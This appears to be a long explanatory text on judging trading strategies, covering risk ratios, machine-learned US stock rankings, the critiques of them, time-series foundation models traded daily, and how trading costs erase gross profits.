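The Calmar ratio also depends on how often returns are measured. Harding, in *The pros and cons of drawdown as a statistical measure of risk*, notes that daily data give larger drawdowns than monthly data from the same investment. The 6 percent loss in May is the change between two month-ends. If the portfolio had been down 9 percent in mid-May and then partly recovered, daily data would have shown it, and the Calmar ratio would have been about 1.3 or lower.

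Autocorrelation also affects drawdowns, because losses that come together produce deeper drawdowns, as the reordered year shows. Burghardt and Liu (2012), in *It's the autocorrelation, stupid*, call the effect potentially huge, even between track records with the same length, average return and volatility. This dependence on order is useful because a strategy's tendency to lose for months on end will show up in its drawdowns over time, but not in a Sharpe ratio annualised by √12.

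### Return over a benchmark

None of these ratios shows how much of a return came from the forecast and how much from the market. A model that outputs "buy" every day will have a high Sharpe ratio if the share triples. Macrosynergy's *Measuring the value-added of algorithmic trading strategies* summarises a paper in which Jean Dessain makes this objection to the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios. Dessain trained five kinds of algorithm on 28 American shares and produced 980 series of daily returns from a five-year test. Most of the usual error measures had no significant correlation with the profits or with the three ratios, much as Leitch and Tanner had found for interest rates. Dessain proposes dividing a strategy's return by an estimate of its extreme losses and comparing the result with the same figure for buying and holding the asset. A score above 1 means that the algorithm improved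 on buying and holding.

The more common tool is the information ratio, which is a Sharpe ratio calculated on the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's:

information ratio = average return over the benchmark ÷ standard deviation of that difference

The denominator, once annualised, is called the tracking error. Suppose the benchmark returned 3, -2, 2, 1, -5, 4, 2, -1, 2, -3, 5 and 0 percent in the same twelve months, a total of 8 percent. The monthly differences are then 1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 1, 0, 0, 1, -1, 1 and 1, totalling 4 percent. Their standard deviation is 0.78 percent a month, which annualises to a tracking error of 2.7 percent, so the information ratio is 4 ÷ 2.7, or 1.48. Definitions of the ratio vary, and the M6 forecasting competition used its own.

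The ratio of 1.48 measures the portfolio's lead over the benchmark relative to how much that lead varied, while the Sharpe ratio of 0.95 measures its return above the risk-free rate relative to the volatility of that return. The first is higher because the portfolio followed the benchmark closely, so even a modest lead was steady. With one year of returns, the standard error is still about 1.

The portfolio tended to beat the benchmark in months when the benchmark rose, and the two months in which it lagged were both bad ones for the benchmark. Its beta against the benchmark, estimated by regression, is 1.22. That extra exposure accounts for about 1.8 of the 4 points of outperformance, and the remaining 2.2 are alpha. Some analysts therefore calculate the information ratio by dividing alpha by the standard deviation of the regression's errors, so that a portfolio can't earn a high score just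 by taking more market risk.

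## Machine-learned rankings of US stocks, month by month

Many studies of machine-learned return forecasts follow the design of *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). In that paper, Gu, Kelly and Xiu forecast the next month's return on almost every listed American share, ranked the shares by forecast, and simulated a long-short portfolio over 30 years. The portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio was 2.45 with equal weights and 1.35 with value weights, against 0.51 for holding the S&P 500. Later researchers have asked how much of the simulated return an investor could have earned.

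### Data, models and test years

The data cover almost 30,000 shares from March 1957 to December 2016, with an average of more than 6,200 in any month. For each share there are 94 characteristics, such as company size, recent returns and trading volume, and 74 industry labels. Eight further measures, such as the Treasury bill rate, describe the economy or the market. A characteristic may matter more when, say, interest rates are high, so each of the 94 enters on its own and multiplied by each of the eight measures. That makes 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 predictors.

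To avoid look-ahead bias, the researchers let the models use quarterly accounts only after a delay of at least four months, and annual accounts after at least six. Each month they replaced the values of every characteristic with their ranks among all shares, so that a few extreme values could not dominate.

They compared thirteen models. The simplest were linear regressions, one with all 920 predictors and one with just three (size, the ratio of book value to market value, and past return). The elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Principal components regression and partial least squares first condense the predictors into a few combinations. The sixth model, a generalised linear model, did little better than the plain linear ones. The others were two kinds of decision trees and five neural networks with one to five hidden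 layers. Trees and networks can learn interactions between predictors, such as the tendency of last month's losers to rebound more strongly if they are small companies.

The researchers trained the models on data from 1957 to 1974. They used the next twelve years, 1975 to 1986, for validation, choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty by checking which ones forecast best on data outside the training set. They then forecast 1987 and refitted the models every year until 2016, each time extending the training period and moving the twelve-year validation period forward. Each month in those 30 years, they formed a long-short portfolio from the top and bottom tenths of the ranking.

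| Model | Out-of-sample R² (%) | Monthly long-short return, value-weighted (%) | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted | Monthly long-short return, equal-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three predictors | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 2.11 |
| Principal components | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 2.45 |
| Random forest (trees) | 0.33 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 2.38 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 2.14 |
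| Network, one hidden layer | 0.33 | 1.81 | 1.17 | 2.91 |
| Network, three hidden layers | 0.40 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 3.27 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.39 | 2.26 | 1.35 | 3.33 |

The regression on all 920 predictors had an R² of -3.46 percent, because with so many coefficients it mostly fitted noise. These R² figures compare each model with a forecast of zero excess return. Every model's R² would have been about three percentage points higher if the comparison were with each share's own past average, because that average is a very noisy forecast for a single company.

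Models with more accurate forecasts generally produced more profitable portfolios. The networks did best on both measures, and the elastic net did worst among the models in the table. But the random forest, the boosted trees and the one-layer network had almost the same R², while their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.17. Each ratio has a standard error of nearly 0.2 even after 30 years, so some of that range may be due to luck.

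The four-layer network's value-weighted portfolio returned 27.1 percent a year with a volatility of 20.1 percent. A regression on six common sources of return, including the market, company size and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning), left an alpha of 1.76 percent a month unexplained. These returns are before trading costs, and the portfolio's turnover was about 127 percent a month.

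The choice of weights looks even more important when portfolios are judged by drawdown than by Sharpe ratio. Gu and colleagues calculate maximum drawdown from cumulative log returns, and it was 51.8 percent with value weights and 14.7 percent with equal weights. Dividing twelve times the average monthly return by these figures gives Calmar ratios of about 0.5 and 2.7. The Calmar ratio is therefore about five times as high with equal weights as with value weights, while the Sharpe ratio is less than twice as high.

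### How an R² below 1 percent can produce a large spread

A model with an R² of 0.4 percent leaves 99.6 percent of the squared returns unexplained. A made-up market shows why it can still be profitable. Suppose that a share's monthly excess return averages 0.8 percent with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and that true expected returns vary across shares around that average with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

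A model that estimated every expected return exactly would have an R² of (0.8² + 0.7²) ÷ 15², or 0.5 percent. The rest of the variation comes from news that nobody could have forecast. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth averages the same distance below it. The top group's expected return is then about 2.0 percent and the bottom group's about -0.4 percent, a spread of about 2.5 percent a month.

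With this advantage, a share from the top group would beat one from the bottom group only about 55 percent of the time. But each group contains 620 of the 6,200 shares, and most of their good and bad luck cancels out in the average. If each share's luck were independent of the others', the spread would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 ÷ 620), or 0.85 points, and an annual Sharpe ratio of 10.

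Portfolios of real shares fall far short of that ratio because the shares move together. If the top group contains many small technology companies, a bad month for such companies hurts hundreds of holdings at once, and adding more of them does not reduce that risk. Value weighting also puts much of the money into a few large holdings. The four-layer network's value-weighted spread had a standard deviation of 5.8 percent a month, about seven times that in the example, where each share's luck is independent.

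More than half of the R² in the example, 0.28 of the 0.50 percent, comes from the 0.8 percent average. That part of the forecast is the same for every share, so it doesn't help rank them, just as adding five points to every forecast did not change the portfolio of ten stocks. Two models with the same R² can therefore differ in how well they rank shares.

A small R² can also be valuable for timing the whole market. Gu and colleagues added up their forecasts for individual shares to forecast the S&P 500, and the three-layer network had a monthly R² of 1.80 percent. They cite a formula by Campbell and Thompson for the Sharpe ratio of an investor who uses such a forecast:

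new ratio = √((old ratio² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²))

The formula uses monthly Sharpe ratios. An annual ratio of 0.51 is 0.147 a month, which squares to 0.022, so adding an R² of 0.018 nearly doubles the numerator. This raises the annual ratio to about 0.7. In a simulation with limits on borrowing and no short sales, the timing strategy reached 0.77.

### The smallest companies

Gu and colleagues defend equal weighting, despite the influence it gives small companies, because they also trained their models to treat every share's forecast error equally. When they dropped companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, the four-layer network's equal-weighted Sharpe ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.69. The dropped companies therefore account for about two thirds of the gap between the equal-weighted ratio and the value-weighted ratio of 1.35.

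Small companies' shares are expensive to trade and often hard to borrow for a short sale, so a mispricing can last for years without anyone being able to profit much from it. Some of the measured profit may come only from how prices are recorded. Suppose dealers will buy a share at 1.90 dollars and sell it at 2.10. If the last trade of one month is at 1.90 and the last trade of the next is at 2.10, the database records a gain of 10.5 percent although the dealers' prices have not changed. The share will also seem to have fallen in the first month and rebounded in the second. Last month's return was the most influential predictor across the models, and the rebound it captures was strongest among small companies' shares.

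Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2019), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, examined where the profits come from. They repeated the exercise with a three-layer network for 1987 to 2017 and then removed shares that are hard to trade. Their *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* gives the equal-weighted results, in percent a month:

| Shares included | Top group | Bottom group | Long-short return | Alpha after six common sources of return |
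|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.35 | -0.12 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| Without the smallest companies (microcaps) | 1.52 | 0.27 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Rated companies, without those near a downgrade | 1.77 | 1.10 | 0.67 | -0.03 |

Removing microcaps halves the return and removes most of the alpha. It sharply reduces the number of stocks, from 5,320 to 1,928 in 1987, but only modestly reduces the amount of money an investor could invest. The network had trained on all stocks, which might have put it at a disadvantage among larger companies. When Avramov and colleagues retrained it without microcaps, the return rose only to 1.51 percent.

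The last row leaves out every company from twelve months before a credit downgrade until twelve months after it. No investor knows a year ahead which companies will be downgraded, so the row does not show what a cautious investor would have earned. Without these companies, the bottom group's return rises from 0.06 to 1.10 percent, which means that much of the gain from short sales came from companies heading into financial trouble. A model that identifies such companies in advance has real forecasting skill, but their shares are among the hardest to sell short.

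How stocks are weighted can determine whether a portfolio makes any profit. When Avramov and colleagues ranked stocks with an ordinary linear regression, long-short portfolios built from the same forecasts earned 1.22 percent a month with equal weights and 0.08 percent with value weights.

Gu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that their models do more than exploit illiquid shares. The three-layer network's R² was 0.70 percent among the 1,000 largest companies and 0.45 percent among the 1,000 smallest. This is weaker support than it seems, because large companies' shares are usually less volatile, which can make R² higher among them even if the ranking earns less there. If the standard deviation in the made-up market were 10 percent instead of 15, forecasting 0.8 percent for every share would give an R² of 0.64 percent without ranking anything.

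The short side of Gu and colleagues' value-weighted portfolios was roughly flat after 2000, so the later profits came mainly from shares that an investor could buy without short selling. Avramov and colleagues also find that the network's signals were profitable in long positions and in recent years.

### Predictors chosen with hindsight

Li, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, point out that the 94 characteristics come from published research, much of it written long after 1987. One of the more influential is asset growth, the rate at which a company's total assets expand, which Cooper, Gulen and Schill examined in a study published in 2008. An investor in 1987 would hardly have singled it out from thousands of other accounting figures.

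This kind of hindsight can make worthless characteristics look profitable. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 characteristics on data from 1957 to 2016, and that each one's long-short return has a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percent a month. By luck, about 23 of them will have average returns more than two standard errors above zero, and those 23 will average about 0.27 percent a month. If only these 23 are published, they will tend to look equally good in the training years and the test years, so a model trained to use them on the early years alone will still seem to work in the test years. If their returns are uncorrelated, a portfolio divided equally among them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 in the test years.

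Published predictors are not all luck, although their returns tend to shrink after publication. Gu and colleagues checked that their models could identify useless predictors by adding five made-up characteristics, which ended up among the least influential. The check does not address hindsight, because nobody had selected those five for their past success.

Li and colleagues tried to simulate an investor who has no such list. They took 240 items from company accounts and applied up to 76 standard transformations to each, such as growth rates and ratios to other items. This produced 18,113 candidate predictors, chosen without regard to whether they had ever predicted returns. They then used boosted trees to find the useful ones from past data alone. The test covered 1987 to 2019 and left out financial companies and shares priced below one dollar.

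The long-short portfolio earned 0.92 percent a month with equal weights, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.92, and 0.40 percent a month with value weights, with a ratio of 0.29. Both returns are statistically significant, so the forecasts had some predictive power. But the value-weighted ratio is lower than an index fund's over roughly the same years. Neural networks did worse than the trees, and their value-weighted returns were not significant.

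The researchers also fitted and judged the trees on the same years, 1987 to 2019. These in-sample portfolios earned more than 3 percent a month with equal weights and more than 2 percent with value weights. The in-sample R² was between 1.21 and 1.65 percent, compared with 0.28 percent out of sample. Li and colleagues had expected such a gap, based on a theory by Martin and Nagel. In that theory, investors have too many possible predictors to learn from, so patterns appear in past data that no investor could have known about at the time.

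Hindsight does not explain the whole difference between Sharpe ratios of 2.45 and 0.92. Li and colleagues say they did not intend a direct comparison. Their accounting data exclude recent price movements, which were the strongest predictors for Gu and colleagues, and their forecasts are for a year ahead. In a second test, they gave the trees only the past 120 months of returns and squared returns, which an investor in 1987 could certainly have considered. The Sharpe ratios were 0.97 with equal weights and 0.45 with value weights. Both are still far below the published figures, but neither test lets the model combine accounting and price data, as an investor at the time could have done.

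Li and colleagues also accept that published predictors are a natural choice for an economist who wants to measure, after the fact, which shares had high expected returns, since that economist can use everything known today. Their objection applies when someone presents the resulting profits as money an investor could have made. A later version of the paper, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), says that such strategies "cannot be implemented in real time", where the earlier version said that they "may not be".

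### Uncertainty about the forecasts themselves

Barendse and Cheng (2026) point out in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* that the usual standard error of a Sharpe ratio accounts only for luck in the returns and takes the portfolio's positions as given. But those positions depend on forecasts from a model estimated on a limited history, and a different history would have led to different forecasts and a different portfolio.

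The usual standard error is adequate for an investor who wants to know how one particular fitted model performed. Barendse and Cheng instead want to measure the value of the predictors, which they define as the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio rule applied to the true expected returns given those predictors. A fitted model only approximates those expected returns.

The test covers about 2.86 million monthly returns on individual shares, but even that many don't make the approximation almost perfect. All shares have the same Treasury bill rate in a given month, so thousands of shares provide only one observation of it. Many characteristics of different companies also rise and fall together. If the model's estimate of a shared predictor's effect is wrong, its forecasts for all shares are wrong in related ways, and the errors don't cancel out.

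Barendse and Cheng demonstrated this in simulated markets where they knew the true Sharpe ratio. A sound test at the 5 percent level should reject the true value 5 percent of the time. For a market-timing portfolio in one typical setting, the usual test rejected it 10.5 percent of the time with 50 shares and 42 percent with 500. Adding shares made the problem worse because it reduced the random noise in the index, which narrowed the usual confidence interval, but did not remove the shared forecast error. The corrected test rejected the true value 5.3 percent of the time with 50 shares and 6.2 percent with 500.

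The correction uses each month's forecast errors to estimate how much they have distorted the portfolio's results. In the simplest case, an investor holds an index in proportion to its forecast return. If the true expected return is 1.0 and the forecast is 1.2, in arbitrary units, the ideal portfolio would earn 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 on average, but the actual one earns 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2. The correction subtracts the forecast times the difference between the forecast and the realized return, which averages 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, leaving 0.96. The error falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, which is 20 percent squared, so the effects of small forecast errors almost vanish.

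With many shares, the method also has to calculate how much each position would change if the forecasts changed slightly. In an ordinary ranked portfolio, a share near the cutoff for the top group is either fully in or fully out, so Barendse and Cheng make its weight change steeply but smoothly around the cutoff. They correct the average squared return in much the same way as the average return, then calculate the Sharpe ratio from the two corrected averages. They base its standard error on how much the corrected monthly figures vary, so it includes the uncertainty about the forecasts.

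They applied the method to Gu and colleagues' predictors for January 1987 to December 2021, using nine forecasting models and equal weights. The last column shows how many standard errors each long-short portfolio's Sharpe ratio was above the S&P 500's, which was 0.61. A lead of about two or more standard errors is statistically significant.

| Model | R² (%) | Usual Sharpe ratio | Corrected Sharpe ratio | Corrected lead over the S&P 500 (standard errors) |
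|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three predictors | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Elastic net | 0.30 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 3.9 |
| Principal components | 0.24 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 3.3 |
| Partial least squares | 0.24 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 4.1 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.33 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 5.7 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.12 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 3.7 |
| Network, three hidden layers | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
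| Network, four hidden layers | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.34 | -0.3 |
| Network, five hidden layers | 0.08 | -0.01 | -0.08 | -1.6 |

Five of the nine models significantly beat the S&P 500 and two broader market indexes, with or without the correction. Forecast error is therefore not a plausible explanation for the strongest long-short results. The other objections still stand, because the test uses the same published predictors and gives the smallest companies the same weight as the largest.

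The four-layer network, which had the highest Sharpe ratios of any single model in the original study, earned almost nothing here. Its R² also fell, from 0.39 to 0.07 percent. Barendse and Cheng used nearly the same data, with five more years, but they used a different penalty in training and averaged the forecasts of three fitted networks. Seemingly modest training choices can determine whether a deep network finds any pattern in such noisy data, and an investor would have had to make those choices in advance.

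The evidence does not support the original result for market timing. None of the nine strategies for timing the S&P 500 significantly beat any of the three indexes, with or without the correction. The best strategy, based on the one-layer network, had a usual Sharpe ratio of 0.61, the same as the index itself. By the usual test, all nine ratios are significantly above zero, but so is the ratio of an investor who never trades. After the correction, only six of the nine remain significant. The two-layer network's ratio falls only from 0.492 to 0.487, but its standard error rises from 0.196 to 0.273, so the ratio is no longer significant.

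## Time-series foundation models traded daily, before and after costs

Gu and colleagues gave their models 94 characteristics of each company and traded once a month. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (November 2025, revised a year later), Rahimikia, Ni and Wang gave their models only each share's past returns and traded every day. Several of the resulting portfolios had annual Sharpe ratios above 6 before trading costs. After a charge of 0.2 percent a day, nearly all of them lost money.

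The study is mainly about time-series foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on data series from many fields in the hope that they can forecast series they weren't trained on. The idea comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word. Chronos, from Amazon, divides each past value by the series' average absolute value, rounds the result to one of a fixed set of levels, and predicts the next level as if it were a word. The researchers randomly sampled 20 such predictions for each share and day and used their average as the forecast. TimesFM, from Google, cuts the unrounded series into blocks and predicts the values that come after the last one.

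### Three ways to train the models

The researchers used each kind of model in three ways. They ran it as released, fine-tuned it by continuing its training on stock returns, and trained smaller versions from scratch using only financial data.

For comparison, they tested ten conventional models, including linear regressions, small neural networks and boosted trees. CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, had the highest Sharpe ratio of the ten at most input lengths and became the main benchmark.

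The researchers retrained the models every year on an expanding window that started in 1990, and tested them on the years 2001 to 2023. Each forecast used the share's last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns (roughly a week, a month, a year and two years). The released models were an exception to the yearly retraining, because their developers had trained them once, on public data that may overlap with the test years. Results for the released and fine-tuned models may therefore contain look-ahead bias. The models trained from scratch avoid this problem, but each had to be retrained for every test year.

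At the end of each day, the researchers ranked American shares by their forecast return for the next day. The portfolio bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth, with equal weights and half the total position on each side. The test excluded shares priced below five dollars and the smallest 5 percent of companies, which left about 3,100 shares on an average day and about 310 in each group. To earn the next day's full return, an investor would have had to trade at the same closing price that the forecast used as an input.

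### Accuracy and profit side by side

These are the results for the 512-day input, before trading costs:

| Model | R² (%) | Directional accuracy (%) | Annual return (%) | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | -0.03 | 51.16 | 46.98 | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, as released | -1.37 | 51.01 | 20.17 | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | -1.89 | 50.27 | -0.94 | -0.32 | -0.18 |
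| Chronos, from scratch | -0.59 | 51.36 | 36.84 | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, as released | -2.80 | 49.82 | -1.47 | -0.18 | -0.25 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | -146.79 | 49.97 | -4.14 | -0.73 | -0.07 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | -14.75 | 51.12 | 30.12 | 3.61 | 0.51 |

Every R² is negative, so forecasting a zero return for every share would have produced smaller squared errors than any of these models. Across the four input lengths, CatBoost had the R² closest to zero, from -0.25 to -0.03 percent, and its directional accuracy stayed around 51 percent, yet its Sharpe ratio was between 5.70 and 6.72.

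R² is a poor guide to the portfolio results. TimesFM trained from scratch had a much worse R² than fine-tuned Chronos, but its Sharpe ratio was 3.61, compared with -0.32 for Chronos. Toto, another released model, had an R² of -110.78 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10, close to CatBoost's. When the researchers made the blocks in TimesFM four times as long in a separate experiment, its R² improved by about 45 percentage points but its Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66.

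With only five days of input, the released Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of -3.99. A ratio that far below zero is evidence that the ranking contained information, because an uninformative ranking would have had a ratio near zero. The researchers suggest that the model predicted recent movements would continue, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. They did not flip the ranking because that would have required knowing the right sign in advance, though an investor might have learned it from earlier years. Fine-tuning raised the ratio for the five-day input to -0.80 but lowered the ratio for the 512-day input from 2.92 to -0.32, so it weakened the good rankings as well as the bad ones. The best ratio of any fine-tuned Chronos or TimesFM model was 0.07.

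### Why 51 percent accuracy means an R² near zero

Suppose that a share moves up or down by the same amount, m, every day, and that a model predicts the direction correctly with probability p. When the model predicts a rise, the average return is

p × m − (1 − p) × m = (2p − 1) × m

This average is also the forecast with the smallest squared error. With p at 51 percent, it is 2 percent of m, because the model is wrong almost as often as it is right. The forecast's R² is (2p − 1)² = 0.02², or 0.04 percent.

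Real returns vary in size, which lowers the figure further. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, derives the general version:

R² = κ × (2p − 1)²

To calculate κ (kappa), Zhang divides each return by the volatility expected at the time, then divides the square of these scaled returns' average absolute value by their average squared value. If all the scaled returns were the same size, κ would be 1. For a normal distribution it is about 0.64, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index, where extreme returns are more common.

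With κ at 0.55, CatBoost's accuracy of 51.16 percent corresponds to an R² of 0.55 × 0.0232², or 0.03 percent. Its actual R² is -0.03 percent, only 0.06 percentage points lower. An accuracy of 55 percent would correspond to an R² of just 0.55 percent.

The formula assumes that the naive forecast is a return of zero, as in the study by Rahimikia and colleagues, and that the model scales its forecasts to minimise squared error. It also assumes that nobody can forecast the size of a move beyond its expected volatility, and that the model's chance of being right does not depend on how large the move turns out to be. A model that predicts large moves better than small ones can exceed the formula's R². Zhang derived the link for a single series, so it is only a rough guide when applied to thousands of shares at once.

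R² can fall far below zero when forecasts are too large. If every forecast is c times the right size, R² equals its best possible value multiplied by (2c − c²). It is zero when forecasts are twice the right size and negative when they are larger. For the released Chronos, with an accuracy of 51.01 percent, the best possible value is about 0.022 percent. Forecasts nine times too large would multiply this by −63 and give about −1.4 percent, close to the reported −1.37. The real errors were surely less uniform. But multiplying every forecast by nine leaves the ranking unchanged, just as adding five points did in the example of ten stocks, so a portfolio built on the ranking would be unaffected.

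Zhang checked the formula by simulating forecasts for the two indexes at 20 levels of accuracy, with 100 sets of forecasts at each. When accuracy was modest, some correctly scaled forecasts still had a negative R² because their correct predictions happened to fall on days when the index moved little.

As with the monthly rankings, such a small advantage can be profitable when the portfolio spreads it over hundreds of shares, and this portfolio also makes new bets every day. CatBoost's portfolio had an annualized return of 46.98 percent, or an average of 0.186 percent per trading day (46.98 ÷ 252), with a daily standard deviation of 0.46 percent. Its daily Sharpe ratio was therefore only 0.40, but multiplying by the square root of 252 gives an annualized ratio of 6.4.

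### Where the gross profits came from

Most of the profit came from small companies. In a portfolio built only from the smallest quarter of companies, CatBoost earned 126 percent a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 12.69. In one built only from the largest quarter, it earned 1.4 percent, with a ratio of 0.16. For Chronos trained from scratch, the ratios were 10.99 and 0.82. This helps explain why both models' Sharpe ratios in the table above are so much lower with value weights.

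The researchers do not establish why the small-company results are so high. One possible cause is the bounce between dealers' buying and selling prices, which matters more in daily than in monthly data because a single bounce is larger relative to a day's return. The researchers cite Nagel, who found a Sharpe ratio of 8.44 for a daily strategy that bet on reversals in transaction prices, and Avramov, Chordia and Goyal, who found that short-term reversal profits were largest in illiquid shares but smaller than the estimated cost of trading them.

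### What a trade costs

The most visible cost is the commission a broker charges for carrying out an order. Another is the bid-ask spread. If dealers will buy a share at $19.98 and sell it at $20.02, an investor who buys or sells loses 2 cents against the mid-price of $20. That is 0.1 percent, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Small companies' shares usually have wider spreads.

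A large order also moves the price against the investor, which is called price impact. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, assume that buying or selling 1 percent of a share's daily trading volume moves its price by 0.1 percent. An order for 5 million dollars in a share with a daily volume of 500 million dollars then costs 5,000 dollars. An order ten times as large moves the price ten times as far and applies that move to ten times as many dollars, so it costs 500,000 dollars. Price impact therefore limits how much money can be invested in a strategy.

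Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares. Unlike the other costs, this fee grows the longer a position stays open. A fee of 3 percent a year is about 1.2 basis points per trading day. For small, illiquid stocks, the fee can be much higher, the lender may recall the shares, or there may be none to borrow.

### The break-even cost of a daily strategy

Leaving borrowing fees aside, the usual calculation charges a fixed percentage on every trade. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) uses this form:

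net return = gross return − cost per trade × turnover

Turnover here is the sum of all changes in the portfolio's weights, so it counts both purchases and sales. Setting the net return to zero gives the break-even cost:

break-even cost = gross return ÷ turnover

CatBoost's portfolio with the 512-day input earned 18.6 basis points on an average day. If all its holdings changed every day, the investor would close 100 percent of the old positions and open 100 percent of new ones, for a turnover of 200 percent. The break-even cost would be 18.6 ÷ 2, or 9.3 basis points per trade. Replacing fewer positions raises it (the table ignores the small trades that restore equal weights):

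| Share of positions replaced each day | Daily turnover | Break-even cost per trade (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200% | 9.3 |
| 75% | 150% | 12.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 18.6 |
| 25% | 50% | 37.3 |

With full replacement, the four-cent spread on the 20-dollar share would use up the whole profit before any commission, price impact or borrowing fee.

Less frequent trading gives each position more time to earn back its cost. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, tested forecasts for 1,707 Chinese shares from 2021 to 2025 and replaced the portfolio every five days. The portfolio built on one of their neural networks earned 34 percent a year before costs, with a turnover of 667 percent a month, or about 80 times its base value in a year. If that figure counts every purchase and sale, the break-even cost is 34 percent ÷ 80, or about 42 basis points per trade. If it counts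 replacing one share with another as a single transaction, the break-even cost is about 21 basis points. Papers follow both conventions, so readers need the definition of turnover to interpret a break-even cost. The portfolio built on Liu and Zheng's main model still had a significantly positive return at a cost of 10 basis points per trade.

### Net results at 20 and 40 basis points

Rahimikia and colleagues charge costs differently. Every day they deduct 20 or 40 basis points from the value of every position, including those kept from the day before. In a third, mixed scenario, they deduct about 11 basis points for large companies and 21 for small ones, based on price-impact estimates by Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz.

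The table includes versions of TimesFM that the researchers trained on additional data. They first expanded the training data from American to global returns. Then they added either monthly characteristics of companies or artificial series, drawn at random from a mathematical model that has nothing to do with finance. The artificial series helped about as much as the real characteristics, which suggests that the model benefited from the size and variety of its training data as well as from their financial content. The figures are Sharpe ratios for equal-weighted portfolios with the 512-day input:

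| Model | No costs | 20 basis points | 40 basis points | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | -0.47 | -7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, from scratch | 5.42 | -2.00 | -9.42 | -1.34 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | 3.61 | -2.43 | -8.48 | -1.76 |
| TimesFM, global returns and company characteristics | 7.62 | -0.07 | -7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, global returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.06 | -6.95 | 0.71 |

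At 20 basis points, only the last model has a positive ratio, and it is barely above zero. At 40, every reported model has a negative ratio, whatever its input length.

A charge of 20 basis points on each of 252 days adds up to 50.4 percent a year. CatBoost's gross return was 46.98 percent, so it lost 3.4 percent after costs. Dividing that loss by its volatility of 7.35 percent gives the ratio of -0.47. At 40 basis points the annual charge is 100.8 percent, about twice what the best portfolio in the table earned.

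Whether this method is too harsh depends on turnover. An investor charged on positions pays 20 basis points a day even if nothing changes. If the charge applied to trades instead, replacing half the positions would also cost 20 basis points a day, because selling the old half and buying the new one adds up to 100 percent turnover. Replacing all of them would cost 40. The 20-basis-point scenario therefore overstates costs for a portfolio that replaces fewer than half its positions each day and understates them for one that replaces more. The same applies to the mixed scenario, where a few models remain slightly profitable. If most positions changed daily, charging the same rates on each trade would turn those small profits into losses.

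None of the scenarios includes a separate fee for borrowing shares. The annual Sharpe ratios of all the models also tended to fall towards the end of the test period, so a 23-year average overstates what the strategies earned in the most recent years, even before costs.

### What the gross comparison can settle

Rahimikia and colleagues call their portfolio tests an "economic horse race". They interpret the gross Sharpe ratios as a comparison of how well the models rank shares under a common rule, not as a measure of profits an investor could have made. The net results support their view that the ratios do not measure achievable profits, but the claim that they compare ranking ability needs more care.

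Chance variation in the returns is unlikely to explain the larger gaps in Sharpe ratio. Lo's formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 for a Sharpe ratio estimated from 23 years of daily returns, and CatBoost's Sharpe ratio is almost 1 higher than that of Chronos trained from scratch.

The way the researchers chose the models is a bigger concern. They trained several sizes of each model from scratch and featured the ones with the best portfolio results in the test years. For the released Chronos, they featured the largest version, although a much smaller one had a higher Sharpe ratio with the long inputs. These choices make training from scratch look more advantageous than it was. The released Toto also did better than Chronos trained from scratch, but it was one of more than a dozen released models and may have seen some of the test data.

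Which model does better also depends on how the portfolio is weighted. With equal weights, CatBoost scores 6.39 and Chronos trained from scratch scores 5.42, but with value weights CatBoost scores only 0.32 and Chronos 1.04. CatBoost wins the headline comparison because it ranks small companies better, so an investor who can trade only large companies would prefer the Chronos ranking.

Comparing models by gross return also leaves out differences in turnover. Suppose that two models each earn 18 basis points a day before costs, but one replaces 90 percent of its positions daily and the other 30 percent. At 10 basis points for each purchase or sale, the first pays 18 basis points a day and earns nothing, while the second pays 6 and keeps 12. A charge on positions instead of trades would leave their returns equal. The study's cost scenarios therefore cannot show which models' forecasts change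 slowly enough to be worth trading.

### Portfolios that take costs into account

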